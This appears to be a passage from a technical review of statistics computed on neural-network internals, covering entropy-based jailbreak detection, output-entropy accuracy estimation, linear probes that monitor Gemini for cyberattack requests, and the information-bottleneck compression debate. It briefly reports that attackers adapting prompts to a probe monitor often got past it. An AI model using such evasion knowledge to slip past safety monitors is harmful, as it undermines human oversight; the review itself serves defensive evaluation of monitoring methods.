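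The scores may also reflect how the datasets are written. In Llama, the highest entropy at the first layer has an AUROC of 0.930, although the model has hardly processed the prompt by then. Prompt length, vocabulary or sentence form could explain this. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with such simple baselines to future work.

A harder test supports this suspicion. It took its benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which contains harmless requests on sensitive topics, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. These values are below chance, so harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal captures the structure of a prompt and not its harmfulness.

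The study also didn't check whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. The Llama and Gemma versions it used are base models, which lack the safety training that a jailbreak is supposed to defeat. The study therefore shows that entropy trends can distinguish some collections of prompts, but not that they can detect successful jailbreaks.

### Estimating accuracy from output probabilities

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, use the entropy of the model's actual output instead of a middle layer, and measure it over the answer instead of the prompt. Many commercial services reveal the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, so the sum covers just those:

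$$\tilde H_t = -\sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } 20} p_t(v) \log p_t(v).$$

The method summarises each answer by statistics such as the mean, maximum and quantiles of this entropy. A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, converts these statistics into a probability that the answer is correct. Averaging these probabilities over a group of questions estimates the model's accuracy on that group.

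The main test covered nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten mathematics and science benchmarks. With a classifier trained on one easy and one hard benchmark (GSM8K and OlympiadBench), the accuracy estimates for the other eight benchmarks were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Their correlation with the true accuracies was 0.83 to 0.99. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty instead increased the average error to between 9 and 19 points.

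A much simpler rule did at least as well. It sets a threshold for the highest entropy in each answer and calculates the share of answers on the right side of it. Across all combinations of training benchmarks, its median error was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. On the easy-and-hard pair, both had a median error of 9. However, the classifier can also learn from graded scores.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used this flexibility to predict the scores that another language model gave to answers in real conversations. For four of the nine models, the predicted and actual average scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.91 across 11 kinds of task. For the other five, the correlations weren't distinguishable from zero. Answer length alone predicted the scores much less well for three of the four models, so it doesn't explain those three results.

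The estimates are more reliable for groups than for individual answers. Group estimates could be accurate even when the classifier barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because individual errors cancelled out in the average. Output entropy may therefore help find topics on which a model has become less accurate, but it's a weaker basis for rejecting a particular answer.

### Trained probes as the alternative

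Anyone with access to the hidden states can also train a classifier on them directly, using labelled examples. The simplest is a linear probe, which averages a weighted sum over the $n$ tokens of a text:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j .$$

Training chooses the probe's weights $w$ so that high output values indicate, for example, a harmful request. Unlike an entropy, a probe can use any direction in the hidden states that separates the labelled examples.

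In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes classified requests about as accurately as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Their data included harmless requests that resemble attacks, the kind of input on which the entropy trends failed.

Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. The linear probe averages over all tokens, so a few suspicious tokens among thousands have little effect on its score. Using the highest token score instead of the average helped, but attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor still often succeeded.

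The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks, so these results don't show that probes beat entropy scores. Nikolenko and colleagues list the comparison with probes as future work. A fair test would use the same prompts for both methods and include types of harmless prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

Probes are also stable under small numerical changes. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three language models with different batch sizes and numerical precisions, which can change results slightly through rounding. Across 768 trained probes, only 0.076 percent of individual verdicts on prompts changed. Verdicts on generated text changed more often, mainly because rounding sometimes changed the text itself.

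Whole sign masks would be far less stable. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the hidden states by about 1 percent of their length. If pre-activations are centred on zero and shift by a similar proportion, about 0.3 percent of units change sign. In a layer of 3,072 units, that is about ten units per token, so almost no token would keep the same mask. Rounding alone would give the bit-flip rate between two checkpoints a floor of about 0.3 percent, unless both recordings used the same batches and hardware settings.

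## Testing whether a statistic reflects what the network learned

Rounding, sample size and layer width can all change a pattern statistic without any change in what the network has learned. A claim that a statistic reflects learning should therefore pass four checks:

1. Compute the statistic on the same network before training. Random weights already divide the inputs into many regions. In the last layers of the image classifiers that Hartmann and colleagues studied, relative pattern entropy was close to 1 before the first training step.
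2. Train the same architecture on the same inputs with randomly permuted labels. If the statistic hardly changes, it doesn't measure knowledge of the classes.
3. Repeat the measurement with several random seeds and with probe sets of different sizes. Agreement between seeds isn't enough, because saturated estimates also agree closely.
4. Compare the statistic with something simpler, such as the training loss, the size of the weights or the output confidence. If the simpler quantity predicts the same outcome equally well, the patterns add nothing to the prediction.

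### Same patterns, different function

Training can change a network's outputs without changing any activation pattern. In the three-unit example network, raising the third output weight from −2 to −1 changes the output at (1, 1) from 0 to 1 and leaves the outputs at the other three corners unchanged. The network now computes "or" instead of exclusive-or. Because the hidden units are the same, every input keeps its activation pattern, so the pattern entropy and the Hamming distances between inputs' patterns are also the same.

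Two networks can also compute the same function with different activation patterns. For inputs above −10, $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ and $\max(0, x + 10) - 10$ both equal $x$. On the inputs −1 and 1, the first network produces two patterns, with an entropy of 1 bit, while the second produces one pattern, with an entropy of 0.

A measure of how strongly the output responds to the input avoids both problems. It gives the same value for the two networks that compute $x$, but different values for the exclusive-or and "or" networks, whose slopes at (1, 1) are (−1, −1) and (0, 0) respectively.

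### Region transitions and input sensitivity

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of measure on thousands of fully connected image classifiers. Most of their experiments included only networks with 100 percent training accuracy, so the networks differed in how well they classified new images but not training images.

Their sensitivity measure uses the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the class probabilities, which contains the rate at which each probability changes with each pixel. They average its norm $\lVert J(x) \rVert_F$ over test images. To count region transitions, they build a closed path through 28 horizontally shifted copies of a test image, sample points $z_0, \dots, z_{k-1}$ along it, and add up the Hamming distances between successive patterns:

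$$t(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} d_H\big(a(z_i),\, a(z_{i+1})\big), \qquad z_k = z_0 .$$

Neither measure needs labels.

One set of experiments compared pairs of networks that differed in a single respect: correct or random labels, training data with or without shifted copies, ReLU or an activation function that levels off at both ends, and small batches or the whole dataset at each step. In all four comparisons, the choice that gave a smaller gap between training and test accuracy also tended to give a lower Jacobian norm. The number of transitions followed the same pattern in every comparison except the one between batch sizes.

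They then varied everything at once, including width and depth, in 2,160 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 trained on CIFAR-100. The Jacobian norm still correlated with the gap, but the number of transitions generally didn't, because it depended strongly on the number of units. As with the Hamming score for ranking architectures, this dependence matters less when monitoring a single network, and the paired comparisons are closer to that use.

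Training loss predicted generalisation poorly in these experiments. The network that generalised best had a training loss many orders of magnitude higher than some networks that generalised worse. The Jacobian norm therefore predicts generalisation better than this one simple baseline.

Output confidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. With two classes, the probability $p$ of a class changes $p(1-p)$ times as fast as the difference between the two class scores. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the norm of the probabilities' Jacobian is small wherever the network is confident. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well, which suggests that confidence accounts for some of the result. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms far below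 those of correctly classified ones. Confidence would explain these low norms too, since a network can be confident when it is wrong.

Results for input sensitivity were less consistent in a more recent test. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random noise to the outputs of a trained network's hidden units and runs the same image through the network many times. An image's "escape noise" is the smallest noise level at which the network repeats its original prediction in no more than half of the runs. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average escape noise fell steadily as the share of random training labels rose. Results with noise added to the inputs or weights instead had no consistent relationship with that share.

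Novak and colleagues had found that random labels made networks more sensitive to their inputs. The two results don't strictly conflict, since theirs concerns the slope at a point in fully connected networks and the other concerns larger disturbances in a residual network. But their finding may not carry over to other architectures.

Escape noise can change even when the network's function does not. Making a ReLU unit's output ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller leaves the function unchanged, but noise on that unit then has a tenth of the effect. Training on random labels could therefore lower escape noise just by making the units' outputs smaller. Scaling the noise to each unit's typical output would rule this out.

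### Routing information and what it leaves out

Region transitions and sensitivity ignore the labels. Routing information includes them, so it looks like a more direct measure of what a network has learned about its task. It is a case of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Y$ and a region $\Pi$,

$$I(Y;\Pi) = \sum_{y,\pi} p(y,\pi) \log_2 \frac{p(y,\pi)}{p(y)\,p(\pi)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \Pi),$$

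where $H(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the average entropy of the labels within a region. Suppose eight inputs, four from each of two classes, fall evenly into two regions. If each region contains a single class, the routing information is 1 bit. If each contains three inputs of one class and one of the other, it is 0.19 bits, and with two of each it is 0.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* relates this quantity to the information in a layer's actual outputs $T$:

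$$I(Y;T) = \underbrace{I(Y;\Pi)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{I(Y;T \mid \Pi)}_{\text{within-region}} - \underbrace{I(Y;\Pi \mid T)}_{\text{routing loss}} .$$

The within-region term is the information about the label that the outputs add once the region is known, and the routing loss is the information about the label that the region adds once the outputs are known. The table gives the terms, in bits, for three tiny networks, each with two equally likely inputs, one from each class.

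| Network | Inputs | Routing | Within-region | Routing loss | $I(Y;T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, $\max(0, x)$ | −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One unit, $\max(0, x)$ | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two layers that compute $\lvert x \rvert$ | −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the inputs 1 and 2, the unit is on both times, so only the size of its output separates the classes. In the network that computes $|x|$, the two first-layer units have different activation patterns for −1 and 1, but the second layer outputs 1 for both, so no later layer can separate the classes. Routing information is still 1 bit, because a pattern joined across layers includes distinctions that are lost in later layers. Routing information can therefore overstate or understate what the network can use.

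Of the three terms, only routing information can be computed directly from counts. The estimate can't fall with depth, just as the entropy of joined patterns can't, and it can't exceed the label entropy. The paper reports both properties in its networks, but they hold whether or not a network is trained, so neither is evidence of learning.

### Agreement with other estimators

The paper compares routing information with three established estimates of the information that the last hidden layer's outputs carry about the label. Binning divides each unit's range into eight equal intervals, *k*-means groups the outputs into as many clusters as there are classes, and KSG uses distances to nearest neighbours. The comparison covers 75 small networks, of which 30 classify points in a plane that form seven shapes, 30 classify breast tumours, and 15 classify MNIST digits reduced to ten numbers each.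 Across all 75, routing information correlates with binning at 0.91, with *k*-means at 0.92 and with KSG at 0.89.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* presents this as a consistency check and warns that estimators can share a bias. All four methods use the same held-out points, and having too few points can push several of the estimates towards the label entropy at once. Two of the tumour architectures have occupancies of at least 0.90, which is close to saturation.

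Pooling the datasets also exaggerates the agreement. The label entropies differ (0.95, 2.64 and 3.32 bits), so any two estimators that usually recover much of the available information will correlate across datasets. Among the 15 digit networks alone, the correlations are 0.69, 0.72 and 0.76. They also depend on settings. With 30 bins per unit, the correlation with binning on these networks is −0.89 with the Miller–Madow correction and 0.82 without it.

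Disagreement between statistics can be just as misleading. KSG gave values at or near zero for five tumour networks, although four of them classified more than 96 percent of held-out cases correctly. In those four, 23 to 56 percent of the cases passed through a layer whose units were all off, so their outputs in later layers were identical. KSG assumes that such ties don't occur. Routing information has the advantage of handling these cases without difficulty.

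None of this tests whether the estimates depend on learning, since four estimators could agree equally well about an untrained network.

### Training on permuted labels

For that test, the researchers trained some of the same architectures on randomly permuted labels, then measured the routing information about the true labels of held-out points. Each network in the table has three hidden layers, and the values are averages over five seeds. Routing information can't exceed 2.639 bits for the shapes and 0.949 bits for the tumours.

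| Dataset | Units per layer | Accuracy, correct labels | Routing information | Accuracy, permuted labels | Routing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 5 | 97.9% | 1.949 | 19.6% | 1.411 |
| Shapes | 25 | 99.5% | 2.535 | 15.9% | 2.433 |
| Tumours | 5 | 97.4% | 0.767 | 62.5% | 0.469 |
| Tumours | 25 | 97.2% | 0.949 | 63.3% | 0.946 |

The wide network for the shapes is the most striking case. After training on permuted labels, it classifies only 15.9 percent of points correctly, less than the 20 percent it would get by always guessing one of the larger classes. Yet it still has 2.433 bits of routing information, 96 percent as much as the properly trained network.

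Saturation explains the result for the wide tumour network, whose occupancy is above 0.9, but not for the wide shapes network, whose occupancy is about 0.25. In the shapes dataset, neighbouring points usually belong to the same class, so almost any fine division of the plane, including a regular grid, would separate most of the classes even when occupancy is low. Shuffling the held-out labels makes the true information zero, so recomputing the estimate after shuffling would show how much of the 2.433 bits comes from the limited sample.

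The narrow networks do better on the test. Their routing information falls by 28 percent for the shapes and 39 percent for the tumours, but narrow networks that have learned almost nothing about the classes still retain most of it.

Subtracting the permuted value from the trained one doesn't give a reliable measure of learning either. The difference is 0.54 bits for the narrow shapes network and 0.10 bits for the wide one, although the wide one is more accurate. The wide network's estimate was already close to its limit, so it had little room to rise.

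The permuted networks also failed to learn the labels they were trained on. For the shapes, they matched only 20.8 and 22.5 percent of those labels. The control therefore shows how networks that have learned very little divide the inputs, and networks that memorise random labels might divide them differently. Measuring the same networks before training would be a simpler control, but the paper reports only trained networks.

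### Merging regions with similar maps

Merging regions is the paper's remedy for saturation. If $A$ and $A'$ are the matrices of the linear maps that the network applies in two regions, it merges them when the same units of the last recorded layer are on in both and

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert_F}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert A \rVert_F + \lVert A' \rVert_F\big)} \le \varepsilon .$$

For the one-row matrices (1, 0) and (1, 0.2), the ratio is about 0.20, so a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ merges them and a tolerance of 0.1 does not. Merging can only lower the true routing information, because it leaves fewer regions to distinguish.

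If redundant regions caused the high values in the permuted-label test, merging should widen the difference between trained and permuted networks. The table gives that difference in bits before and after merging with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

| Dataset | Units per layer | Difference before merging | Difference after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 5 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Shapes | 25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
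| Tumours | 5 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Tumours | 25 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Merging helps the narrow networks but fails in the wide ones, which most need a correction. In the wide networks, it removes more information from the network trained on the true labels than from the one trained on permuted labels. For the tumours, the network trained on permuted labels ends up with the higher value, 0.932 bits against 0.885.

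The merging rule also does nothing in the first hidden layer, because two different patterns there never have the same units on. In later layers, the rule ignores the constant terms of the affine maps, so it can combine regions that the network treats differently. Suppose a unit's output rises from 1 to 2, drops back to 1, and rises again with the same slope. The rule can merge the two rising stretches into one region even if they contain different classes.

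Raising the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.5 also changed the estimate by up to 0.30 bits, and processing the regions in a different order at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ changed a bias-corrected version by up to 0.15 bits. Computing routing information does not require choosing a bin width or number of clusters, but this advantage is partly lost when merging is necessary.

### The dispute over information compression

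A longer dispute about mutual information in neural networks centred on the choice of bins. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that hidden layers gain information about the labels during a short fitting phase, then lose information about the inputs during a much longer compression phase. They believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

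Their networks used the activation function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and had up to seven layers, each with at most 12 units. The inputs were all 4,096 combinations of 12 binary values. They divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins to estimate the information. They repeated the calculation for 50 random initialisations.

For almost all weights, a layer $T$ in a deterministic tanh network gives a different output for each such input, so $I(X;T)$ stays at the entropy of the inputs, which is 12 bits here. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the fall in the curves must therefore come from the estimates. When they made the bins small enough, the curves flattened at the full entropy.

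A single tanh unit shows the effect. With a weight of 1, it outputs 0.76 and 0.96 for the inputs 1 and 2, and these values fall into different bins. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs become 0.995 and 0.99999, which both fall into the top bin. The binned information drops from 1 bit to 0, although the outputs still differ. A ReLU unit with a weight of 3 would output 3 and 6, which fall into different bins at the same bin width.

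*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe et al., 2019) found this dependence on the activation function in whole networks. With simple binning, tanh networks showed a compression phase as their units approached the flat ends of the tanh curve, while linear and ReLU networks did not. But *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that non-adaptive bins underestimate compression in ReLU networks and that adapting the bins to the outputs reveals more of it, so the result for ReLU networks also depended on the bins.

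The binned curves did measure something real, according to Goldfeld and colleagues. A deterministic layer's outputs depend only on the input, so the binned information equals the entropy of the bins:

$$I(X; \mathrm{Bin}(T)) = H(\mathrm{Bin}(T)).$$

This entropy falls when the outputs gather in fewer bins. Adding a little random noise to every hidden unit makes the true information finite and able to change, which allows the gathering to be studied without bins. In these noisy networks, information fell when the outputs for inputs of the same class moved close together. It could fall even in a linear network, so the flat ends of an activation function aren't the only cause.

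Pattern entropy is the same quantity with two bins per unit, divided at zero. ReLU provides that boundary, so there is no bin width to choose, but the entropy can still saturate. Goldfeld and colleagues observed this when they used two such bins in a convolutional tanh network trained on MNIST. For 10,000 images, the entropy of every layer stayed near its maximum of 9.21 nats (13.3 bits) throughout training. Yet the entropies of most individual units in the third layer fell, and distances between images showed that the classes were separating.

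The evidence is weaker for the claim that compression explains good generalisation. In one noisy tanh network, compression continued in two layers while the test loss was rising. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights so that the units didn't reach the flat ends of the tanh function, compression almost disappeared, but test accuracy was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent without the constraint. One pair of networks can't rule out a connection, but it shows that good generalisation doesn't require compression. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes a strongly overfitted tanh network in which compression occurred, so compression isn't sufficient for good generalisation either.

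Whether compression happens at all is still unsettled. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) considers many earlier analyses unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It studies networks whose units can take only two values, where the information is finite and can be estimated without choosing bins. Even for these networks, it reports estimates only for layers where it considers them reliable.
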